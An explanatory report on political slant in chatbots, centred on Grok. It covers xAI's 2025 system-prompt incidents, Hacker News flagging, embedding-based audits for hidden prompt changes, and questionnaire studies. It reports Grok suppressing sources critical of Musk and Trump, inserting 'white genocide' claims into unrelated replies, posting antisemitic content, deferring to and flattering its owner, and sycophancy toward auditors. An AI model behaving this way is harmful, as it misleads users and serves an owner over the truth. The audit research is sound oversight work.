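# Political bias claims against Grok and other AI chatbots, and whether forum voting hides criticism of AI developers

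## The two allegations and what would count as evidence

Grok is an AI chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2023. People use it in its own app and on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where it also replies in public threads. Musk bought X in 2022, combined it with xAI in March 2025, and brought both into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. The AI unit has since become SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI. KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* covered the announcement of the second change. Much of the research on Grok predates both names and calls the company xAI.

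Musk therefore has final control over both Grok and the network where many people encounter it. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that he held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's voting power before the company sold shares to the public. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for that sale, he keeps control of shareholder votes afterwards, including the election of most of the board. Musk is plainly able to shape Grok's politics, but this doesn't establish whether he has done so.

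People make two allegations in this area, one about what chatbots answer and one about what happens to posts that criticise their makers.

Complaints about biased answers come from opposite directions. President Trump is campaigning against "woke AI", meaning chatbots whose replies carry left-wing assumptions. Musk and his supporters also found Grok too "woke", according to New York Times reporting that FlowingData (2025) quotes, and Fortune (2025) reported that he accused it of "parroting legacy media". Musk's critics allege instead that xAI, his company, bends Grok towards his opinions. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) gives an example of the kind they often cite. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the new answer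 was low fertility rates, one of his causes.

The complaint about posts centres on Hacker News, a technology forum owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Some users say that others hide criticism of Musk, Grok and AI developers generally by reporting it. Such suspicions usually start with something a person saw. In one *Ask HN* thread, a user describes refreshing a discussion every few minutes for almost an hour and noticing nothing wrong, then seeing it hidden within about 30 seconds.

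In this report, *slant* means a consistent tendency in a chatbot's answers to favour one political side, whatever the cause. *Suppression* means that a post becomes less visible because of what it criticises, rather than because it is low quality, off topic or a duplicate.

### Where slant can enter a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model that learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. If the collection leans left or right, the model may too. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the published training data of three models and used language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. (A language model that grades or classifies text is called an *LLM judge*.) Most of the text was not political. In the largest collection, 3.84 percent of documents leaned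 left and 2.17 percent leaned right. The left-leaning share was larger in all six datasets, by factors from about 1.7 to 6.3. On a test set of news articles, the judges missed more left-leaning pieces than right-leaning ones, which would reduce the measured imbalance rather than create it.

The same researchers measured the models' own political stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, in many wordings. Across eight policy issues, these stances correlated at 0.88 with those in the training text. The correlation is strong, but it covers few issues and can't prove that the text caused the stances. OpenAI and xAI don't publish their training data, so the finding applies to ChatGPT and Grok only by analogy.

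Next comes *post-training*, in which developers teach the model how to answer, for instance by showing it example conversations and pairs of better and worse replies. Political material is rarer at this stage but more lopsided. In the example conversations for OLMo 3, the only model whose post-training data Ceron and colleagues could examine, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. The imbalance may be unintentional. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) observes that people who select or rate training examples often introduce bias without meaning to, though some do it deliberately.

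The *system prompt* is much easier to change. It consists of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users usually don't see. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining anything. It is also the easiest layer to test if old versions are public. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok while swapping in instructions that xAI had used at different dates. If the underlying model stays the same, the instructions must have caused any shift in the answers beyond random variation. The reporters used the *API*, which gives software developers direct access to a model without the consumer app's own settings. This is convenient for testers, but a test of the bare model is weak evidence of what users of the app receive.

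Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so the slant of the sources they find can carry over into the reply. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from the same model, GPT 5.1, by restricting each version's searches to news sites with the same leaning and giving it a matching system prompt. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this design how much the sources contributed. Search results also vary in slant without such restrictions. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google did, and right-leaning queries returned more partisan material than neutral ones. Web access may also affect whether a chatbot answers at all. Without it, Grok declined to pick a candidate in 27 of 30 cases in a study reported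 by Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). A reply in which the model won't answer or won't take a side is called a *refusal*.

### Leaning, compared with what, and on purpose?

An accusation of bias runs together three questions: whether the answers lean, what they lean away from, and whether anyone intended it.

Even a direct measurement of political lean can be misread. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's answers averaged 0.72 with people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 with people on the conservative side. Grok's averaged 0.61 and 0.60. Grok's ratings were more balanced because the liberal side liked its answers less than GPT's, while the conservative side liked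 both equally. Grok's averages also hide large differences between issues. The liberal side rated its answers higher on abortion and universal basic income, and the conservative side rated them higher on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Someone who tests only two or three of these issues could appear to show a lean in either direction.

The form of the question also matters. Stray and colleagues let the models answer freely. Other testers use a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one option and cannot give a balanced reply. This can bring out a preference that ordinary users would seldom see.

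Measured bias also depends on the baseline. Suppose a country is debating a tax on sugary drinks. The left-wing party proposes 40 cents a litre and the right-wing party proposes no tax, so the midpoint is 20 cents. The average citizen in a poll wants 8 cents, and a panel of health economists recommends 30. If a chatbot recommends 20 cents, it is neutral relative to the midpoint between the parties, 12 cents to the left of public opinion, and 10 cents to the right of the experts.

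None of the three baselines is obviously correct. The midpoint moves whenever a party does. If the left-wing party doubles its demand to 80 cents, the midpoint rises to 40, and the chatbot now counts as leaning right without having changed. Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views are a political position too, and that taking no position tends to favour the stronger side. Public opinion can be wrong about facts. Experts can estimate how far a tax would cut sugar consumption, but their expertise doesn't settle how much the state should steer people's diets. Stray and colleagues note that nobody has argued for calling either the zero point of a political test or the spread of public opinion "neutral", though much research measures chatbots against one or the other.

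Under their own proposal, an answer is neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal, which avoids picking a position on the issue. An answer with one short paragraph for each side did best by this standard on 60 percent of the issues, with average scores of 0.68 and 0.69. On abortion, however, conservatives approved of it far less than of an answer that took their side, because some people object to hearing the other side at all. Stray and colleagues also confine the method to disputes about values, which is sensible because approval is a poor guide to fact.

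Another way to avoid the problem is to test for *even-handedness* by comparing a chatbot's responses to opposed political requests and checking whether it helps equally well and equally willingly with both. This works when the requests really are mirror images, but it works badly when the evidence lies mostly on one side. The political scientist Andy Hall, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini was asked who had harmed society more, Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler, and said it was up to each individual to decide.

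Bias can be measured even when people disagree about the right baseline, because some findings hold under several of them. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted which parties and politicians came up when automated users typed neutral queries before the 2024 European Parliament elections. They compared each political family's share of mentions with an equal share and with its share of past votes, current polls and news coverage. Search engines mentioned the far right more than any of these baselines would predict, so the finding doesn't depend on which of them is chosen. The evidence of bias was weaker for chatbots, whose answers were more balanced, and the European part of the study included only 128 of those answers.

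Intent is the hardest of the three to establish, and Fisher and colleagues doubt that an outsider can ever fully do so. A measured lean is poor evidence of intent, since lopsided training text could produce one without anyone choosing it. An owner's views are also a poor guide to how a model will answer. In late summer 2025, Hall and two colleagues had a representative sample of Americans judge the answers of the major models, and Grok's were rated the most left-slanted, despite its owner's vocal contempt for "woke" AI. (Stray and colleagues tested a later Grok and asked their raters a different question, so the two results don't contradict each other.) Showing intent takes more direct evidence, such as the wording of an instruction, an internal message, or a change that follows a complaint from the owner and moves the answer his way.

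### Votes, flags and dead posts

Hacker News users submit links, called stories, and comment on them. Each upvote adds a point, and stories rise on the front page as they gain points and fall as they age. Users with enough *karma* (roughly the upvotes they have received minus the downvotes) can also downvote comments, which fades the text, but stories can't be downvoted, according to the site's FAQ. A user who wants a story to sink can instead *flag* it, which reports that it breaks the rules or otherwise doesn't belong. Flags lower a story's rank, and enough of them can make it *dead*, which hides it from everyone who hasn't turned on the "showdead" setting.

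Users can also restore a dead post by *vouching* for it, which Y Combinator's *Two HN Announcements* introduced as the inverse of flagging. The software restores the post when enough users vouch for it. Flagging and vouching both required 30 karma at the time, a low threshold for regulars that still excluded brand-new accounts.

Moderators, who work for the site, can kill a post themselves, add a "flagged" label (though they seldom do this to stories), cancel flags they think unfair, or take away a user's right to flag. Software kills posts too. A reader who sees the label "dead" therefore can't tell whether users' flags, a moderator or software killed the post. This matters because accusing users of burying criticism is different from accusing the company of it. The same confusion arose in a thread edwintorok (2014) started, *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*. One participant claimed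 that the ranking algorithm penalised stories about social issues, and the reply was that most of the effect came from users' flags and software that detects vote-rigging.

Flaggers also have mixed motives. The moderator who posts as dang says the flags on political stories come from a coalition of people who want little politics on the site and people who dislike the politics of that particular story. Only the second group is doing what the allegation describes, and outsiders can't tell their flags from the others.

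### Why a removed post proves little

Suppose that in one month users post 100 stories critical of an AI developer and 100 favourable ones, and that flags remove 30 of the critical stories. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who collects those removals could accurately report 30 examples, but would probably miss any favourable stories that were removed, because people rarely look for them. If flags also removed 30 favourable stories, then the site's users are quick to flag stories about AI developers in general and did not single out criticism.

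Evidence that voting hides criticism would be a higher removal rate for critical posts than for favourable posts that are otherwise alike. The posts need to be otherwise alike because other differences between them can also produce a gap in removal rates. Suppose a forum has 100 critical stories, of which 80 repeat news already on the site, and 100 favourable stories, of which 20 are repeats. Users flag away half of all repeats and a tenth of new stories, regardless of whom a story criticises. Flags then remove 42 critical stories and only 18 favourable ones, entirely because users dislike repeats.

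Equal totals don't settle the matter either, because they can mask bias. Suppose there are 100 favourable stories, half of them thinly disguised advertisements, and 100 critical stories, all honest. If users flag away 25 of the advertisements, 5 of the honest favourable stories and 30 of the critical stories, they remove 30 from each side, but an honest critical story is three times as likely to be removed as an honest favourable one.

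Chance could also produce a gap. With 100 stories in each group and removal rates of around 30 percent, a gap of five or six points could easily be luck, which would become an unlikely explanation only at about 13 points. The cleanest test would be to write pairs of posts that differ only in which company they criticise, or in whether they criticise or praise it, and toss a coin to decide which one to post.

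Outsiders who would rather count real posts will find that the most convenient source, Hacker News's public data feed, lacks the posts they most need for the comparison. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes dang explaining that Hacker News had to leave dead posts, and eventually even merely flagged ones, out of the feed because other sites were displaying them as if they were ordinary posts. That is a respectable reason, but it means researchers have to collect the missing posts from the site itself or ask the moderators.

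## Grok's changed instructions in 2025

Outsiders can inspect more of Grok's instructions than of a forum's flags. xAI confirmed the wording of several instructions it gave Grok in 2025, and in May of that year it promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Its public collection there covers both the chat assistant and the bot that replies on X. Readers can therefore compare a change in the instructions with the answers that followed, but it is much harder to find out who wanted the change and why.

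Musk had a reason to want changes to Grok. Conservative users complained from its debut in late 2023 that it was "woke", and he promised them it would get better, according to Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025). By the spring of 2025 it still often contradicted him, notably on immigration and transgender issues, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out.

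### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and within days users were sharing screenshots in which it answered that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led the company's engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said xAI had patched it, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

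Users then asked Grok who the biggest spreader of misinformation was, using a setting that displays its reasoning, the text it produces before answering. The reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) describes reproducing this once, but by Sunday 23 February Grok was naming Trump again. An X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction, which VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes as "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

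Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction had existed. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, because they thought it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as users complained. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point". When Nolan questioned Grok for an article published the next day, it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

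The instruction is well established, since users found it, a reporter reproduced its effect and the company admitted it. Somebody at xAI deliberately shielded two named men from criticism. Babuschkin is the only source for the claim that one employee acted alone. It is believable, because a system prompt is only text and by his account one person could change it unchecked. The change is also consistent with staff guessing what the owner would like, without an order from him.

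### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May, people who tagged Grok in posts about baseball, animals or taxes got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that there is no evidence of such a campaign. When a user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok discussed farm murders instead. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, describes the same lecture appearing under a video of a kitten at a sink. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern first, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. The replies stopped within hours, and many later disappeared from X.

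xAI explained itself late the following day. In the statement that Platformer quotes, the company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and that this "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It neither named the person nor released the text. It did promise to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

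Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, got Grok to produce what it presented as its instructions, including an order to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have invented the passage, since chatbots often produce plausible but false text about themselves. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* also reports a rival theory from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Fraser thought someone had instructed a second model, hidden from users, to bring up South Africa. In his account, this model processed posts first and passed Grok a "Post Analysis", and Grok's visible system prompt contained no such instruction. If so, publishing that prompt would not have exposed the change.

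Whichever version is right, a person wrote a political instruction, as xAI acknowledged in its statement. Over-compliance with users can't explain the episode, because the users were asking about topics such as kittens and baseball. If Grok had only picked up its owner's opinions, it would not have started adding them to unrelated answers one morning and stopped the same day.

The replies are odd for propaganda, because Grok typically called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. If the wording Tufekci obtained is close to the actual instruction, the instruction controlled the subject of Grok's replies much better than their conclusion.

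Suspicion fell on Musk, who grew up in South Africa and was posting about the persecution of its white population that same week. Landymore calls him "exactly the kind of person who would do something like this", which is a judgement of his character. The evidence would look the same if an employee who shared his views, or hoped to please him, had made the change. xAI did concede that its review process had failed, three months after Babuschkin blamed an unreviewed change for the previous incident.

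Also in mid-May, Grok told a user it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* records that xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. The company didn't explain how an instruction about one political topic had affected answers about another, so this part of its account is hard to assess.

### July: "politically incorrect" claims and the antisemitic posts

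Musk publicly signalled the July changes after Grok answered in June that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He accused Grok of repeating the established media and said he would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train the next version on. Czopek found that the suggestions included several plain falsehoods, such as the claim that second-hand smoke isn't real.

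On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend the company added two lines to its published prompt, instructing Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, provided they were well substantiated. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the AI education group CivAI, told Fortune that the May prompt had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media, while the new one started from the presumption that the media were wrong.

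After the changes, Grok gave partisan answers. In an exchange reproduced in thezvi's *No, Grok, No*, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be a bad thing and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Asked the same about Republicans, it said no. These answers were not even-handed, although one exchange can't show how Grok usually answered. Its answers about Jewish people in Hollywood also changed. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* compares earlier answers, which linked claims of "Jewish control" to antisemitic myths, with a later one that criticised "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity".

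Grok's answers became far worse on 8 July, when it commented on a troll account named Cindy Steinberg that had mocked children killed in a Texas flood. Grok wrote that people with such surnames "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", and used a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. In other replies it called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that day and took the bot offline.

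Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That is true of some of the posts. The Hitler answer was a reply to a leading question, and neo-Nazi accounts were goading the bot, as NPR reports. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* notes that other antisemitic remarks appeared without clear prompting. A change in users also wouldn't explain why Grok became this compliant overnight.

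xAI supplied a cause a few days later. *Groks instructies* reproduces its statement, in which the company said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added a block of old, discarded instructions to the bot's prompt. The bot ran with them for 16 hours, until xAI disabled it at 3:13 the next afternoon. Engineers tested the instructions piece by piece and blamed three of them:

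- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contains.

### How one line changes answers on many topics

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and picks each one according to how probable it is given all the text before it. For the bot on X, that text includes the system prompt, the thread where someone tagged it, any search results, and the reply so far. A line in the system prompt therefore shifts the probabilities for questions about football as well as questions about Hitler.

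The effect of an instruction depends on the rest of the text. The instruction to reflect a post's tone makes another football joke more likely in a thread of football jokes, and another antisemitic meme more likely in a thread of antisemitic memes. The instruction to be engaging and avoid repetition makes a dull, neutral summary less likely in either thread. The line about offending people makes Grok less likely to refuse or add a caveat. Each line could pass for a harmless note on style, but in a hateful thread all three make a hateful reply more likely.

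The effect can then reinforce itself, because Grok's reply joins the thread and becomes part of the tone it is supposed to match when the next user tags it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the lines reinforced whatever leanings users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". Musk's explanation is therefore consistent with the company's, since users did steer Grok, and they could do so because the instructions had made it follow them.

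The two lines that xAI published over the weekend probably worked differently. When Grok searches the web about a contested question, an instruction to presume media bias makes it more likely to discount news reports and rely on whatever else it has found, such as posts on X or a think tank's paper. The answer about Democrats seems to fit this pattern, but thezvi says the exchange can't show whether someone steered Grok towards conservative sources or it happened to use a partisan one.

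xAI looked for the lines at fault using *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system at a time and checking whether the fault disappears. An ablation can show that a line contributed to the result in that set-up, but not that it would do the same in another chatbot. The discarded block also included an instruction to stick to "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", which evidently wasn't enough to counteract the rest.

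### Was the prompt enough, and did Musk direct it?

Some observers doubted that a few sentences could have had such a large effect. thezvi was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and thought that xAI had probably also retrained the model on new examples. Wyatt Walls, who had exposed the February instruction, pointed to a larger edit two days earlier that removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results.

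The extreme posts seem to have come mainly from the bot's instructions and settings. According to all the reports thezvi had seen, the private Grok in its own tab behaved normally while the public bot was praising Hitler. Retraining a model that both shared should have affected both. xAI could have trained a separate model for the bot, but its statement says the cause was independent of the underlying model. When Grok 4 arrived on 9 July, its prompt again contained the line about politically incorrect claims, which surprised Willison (2025), in *Grok*. If that line had been enough to produce "MechaHitler", the new model should have done the same, though a different model may respond differently to the same words.

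Screenshots are also weak evidence of how common the posts were. People tried repeatedly to provoke Grok and shared the worst results, and users could hide instructions in their messages that wouldn't appear in a screenshot. In the same days, Grok also produced replies stating that Trump's cuts to the weather service had cost lives, so its output wasn't uniformly right-wing.

xAI's account has two gaps. It covers the 16 hours from late on 7 July, but the edits to the published prompt came earlier, and the company did not treat the partisan answers that followed them as a fault. The public record was also missing the part that mattered most. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the line about offending people in the history of xAI's published prompts and didn't find it. The company may have discarded the line before it began publishing. Even so, anyone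 who relied on the public prompts during those 16 hours would have been reading an incomplete set. Willison's remedy is to have GitHub update automatically whenever xAI puts a new prompt into use.

The evidence that Musk directed the changes is much stronger for the weekend's edits than for the antisemitic posts. He had complained about specific answers, announced a change and told users to expect a difference, and the new lines matched his complaints. On 12 July he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler, and that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post. It shows that Musk worked on the instructions himself, though not which lines he wrote or when. He also blamed "garbage" in the underlying model, so he expected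 retraining to fix what the prompt couldn't.

Some of that effort was company policy. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Business Insider reviewed internal documents in which xAI advised the people who label its training examples to mark any that expressed "woke ideology". In the same documents, xAI told them to avoid racism and antisemitism. So the company intended to move Grok's politics, but this evidence doesn't suggest that anyone wanted it to praise Hitler. The most likely explanation for 8 July is that people who had been deliberately loosening the bot's restraints were careless.

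xAI didn't abandon the aim afterwards. Its revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", and it told Grok to presume bias in X users as well as the media, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

Users of Grok 4 soon noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some sensitive questions, a behavior that no published instruction explained. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, and answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering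 sensitive questions*. Howard found that less sensitive topics didn't trigger such a search.

Willison got the same behaviour on the first attempt, including a search of X restricted to Musk's account. He then read the system prompt, which Grok would readily repeat, and the description of its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own.

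The effect of the question's wording supports this reading. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ignored the one-word limit, searched more widely and produced a table of arguments from both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". A secret order to follow Musk should have produced more consistent results, whereas a model searching for an identity to answer from could easily draw on different sources each time.

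xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, the company said, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". Willison (2025) records the fix, a new line requiring that answers "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The evidence for inference by the model is good, because outside tests and the company's account agree. Training may still have encouraged the habit, for example by rewarding answers that Musk's company liked, and the published prompts can't rule that out. For a user who asked Grok's opinion and got Musk's, the effect was the same as if someone had ordered it.

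In November 2025, Grok ranked Musk above leading athletes for fitness and praised his intellect extravagantly. Musk blamed users, saying they had manipulated it with leading questions. That is plausible, since Grok already had a record of going along with its users, but it is also plausible that Grok still tended to defer to Musk as its owner. Asking Grok the same leading questions about other famous people would help to distinguish the two explanations. If it flatters whoever the question names, it is too compliant, but if it flatters mainly Musk, the problem is how it treats its owner.

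### xAI's case that it is removing a bias

xAI's defence of its broader project is that rival chatbots have a liberal bias and that Grok is the correction. Part of this is reasonable. Many studies have found language models leaning left on social issues, and rivals have intervened clumsily too. DiResta recalls that in early 2024 Google's image generator drew Black Founding Fathers and a female pope, even for users who had specifically asked for white Founding Fathers or male popes. Google had apparently been trying to avoid stereotyped pictures. Musk denounced it for this, and DiResta finds it ironic that his own chatbot was imposing a political stance a year later.

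Bias in rival chatbots doesn't show that xAI's edits bring Grok closer to neutral. The answer about political violence that angered Musk in June was accurate, and according to NPR the pattern it described goes back to at least 2001. An edit meant to prevent such answers would make Grok less reliable, even if it made Grok more balanced. Measuring the edits' effects requires a test with swapped prompts, like the one the New York Times ran.

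The company's marketing in 2026 relied on a few striking comparisons. Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when someone asks whether America is on stolen land, and an xAI spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. The three comparisons that Miller describes came from posts on X:

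| Question | Grok | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes | Yes | Complex |
| Is Trump racist? | No | Declined yes or no | Declined yes or no | Declined yes or no |
| Was Trump right to order the strike on Iran? | Yes | No | Declined yes or no | Declined yes or no |

Grok's promoters selected these forced-choice questions, so the answers reveal little about ordinary use. Even at face value, they don't show that Grok is neutral. Grok took the side more agreeable to Trump's supporters all three times, while its rivals took no side on the question about Trump and racism. Grok's "no" on stolen land is as much evidence of a conservative lean as ChatGPT's "yes" is of a liberal one. xAI's July 2025 prompt, by contrast, allowed Grok to ignore a user's required format on a subjective political question and give a non-partisan answer. OpenAI told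 Miller that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, a figure from the company's own testing.

### Detecting an instruction that nobody has published

Users caught most of these changes because the results were absurd or because Grok displayed its reasoning. A subtler instruction might pass unnoticed. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes a way to detect such an instruction using only a chatbot's answers. The method adapts a test that Levin and colleagues devised to check whether someone has copied a company's system prompt.

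An auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive topic and collects several answers to each. Later the auditor asks the same questions again and collects a second batch. Software converts every answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Averaging the lists in each batch gives two vectors, μ₁ and μ₂, and the auditor computes their cosine similarity:

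s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

The value is 1 when the two averages point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

Chatbots word their answers differently every time, so some divergence is normal. To find out how much, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them randomly into two equal groups and computes the similarity again. If only four of 1,000 random splits gave a similarity as low as the real one (an invented example), chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.4 percent of the time. Kröger and Barkett raise an alarm when that percentage is below 5.

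They tried this on prompts they had altered themselves. In one experiment, the altered prompt told the model to believe a political conspiracy theory but never to mention the belief. The questions were general, such as what government should do about economic inequality. For each of three models, the test missed at most one of 62 altered prompts and raised at most one false alarm in 38 comparisons where nothing had changed. With short prompts that gave the model a religious outlook, the test caught 73 to 76 of 77 altered prompts, depending on the model.

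For a more realistic trial, Kröger and Barkett rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Their test flagged all 37 comparisons that involved the altered version and none of the 13 that didn't. However, all 37 used the same rewritten prompt, which was heavy-handed, with references to "biblical values" and limited government. They couldn't test the instruction behind the May incident because xAI never released it.

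An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not whether the change is political or in which direction they moved. The underlying test is sensitive enough to react to a typo in the system prompt. A new model version could also trigger an alarm, as could a change in the news if the chatbot searches the web. An auditor who tests 20 topics a day at the 5 percent threshold should expect about one false alarm daily, even if the developer changes nothing.

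The choice of questions matters too. February's instruction concerned only sources that accused two men of spreading misinformation, so five general questions about government and religion might well have missed it. The method also needs answers from before the change. In the Grok trial, the "neutral" baseline was xAI's own prompt, including its lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims, so the method would not detect a slant that was already there on the first day.

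## Survey questionnaires put to chatbots

A political questionnaire can show whether a chatbot's answers lean left or right, which Kröger and Barkett's test cannot. Researchers began giving such questionnaires to ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, making this the oldest way to measure a chatbot's slant.

### From one statement to a score

Many of these studies use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site places them on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

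One of the statements is "the freer the market, the freer the people". The tester sends the model the statement and the four options and asks for its opinion, usually telling it to pick exactly one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gives "strongly agree" 2 points, "agree" 1, "disagree" −1 and "strongly disagree" −2. The tester multiplies the points by +1 if agreeing is the right-wing answer and by −1 if it is the left-wing one. Agreeing with this statement is the right-wing answer, so a model that picks "disagree" scores −1, which is mildly left-wing.

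The model may answer the same question differently each time, so careful testers repeat it. In an invented example, ten attempts produce seven "disagree", two "strongly disagree" and one "agree", for an average of (−7 − 4 + 1) / 10 = −1. Averaging over all the statements places the model on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right).

The mix of statements also affects the result. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer, 20 where it is the left-wing answer, and six with no political direction. A model that agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26 to the right. Chatbots score well to the left on this test, so if they tend to agree with statements regardless of content, the test understates how far left they lean.

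### Rozado's 2024 study

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. He put each question in a fresh conversation and surrounded it with randomly chosen neutral phrases so that no single wording could skew the results. He used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the permitted answers, and repeated refused questions up to ten times. About a third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly because they were statements that it had no political preferences.

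Nearly all the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.69 on the economic scale (left) and −4.19 on the social scale (libertarian). The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* that Grok was left of centre too. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of the same chatbots as centrists, so a researcher who had used only that test would have found almost no slant. Rozado couldn't explain the discrepancy.

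Those models are long out of date, but Rozado also examined where the slant comes from, a question that still matters. He tested five *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not gone through post-training. Their scores were close to the centre, but this is only weak evidence that post-training creates the slant, because the scores were hard to tell apart from those of random answers and many of the replies were incoherent. When Rozado checked GPT-3.5's classifications against his own reading, the two agreed on 93 percent of the chatbots' replies but only 56 percent of the base models'.

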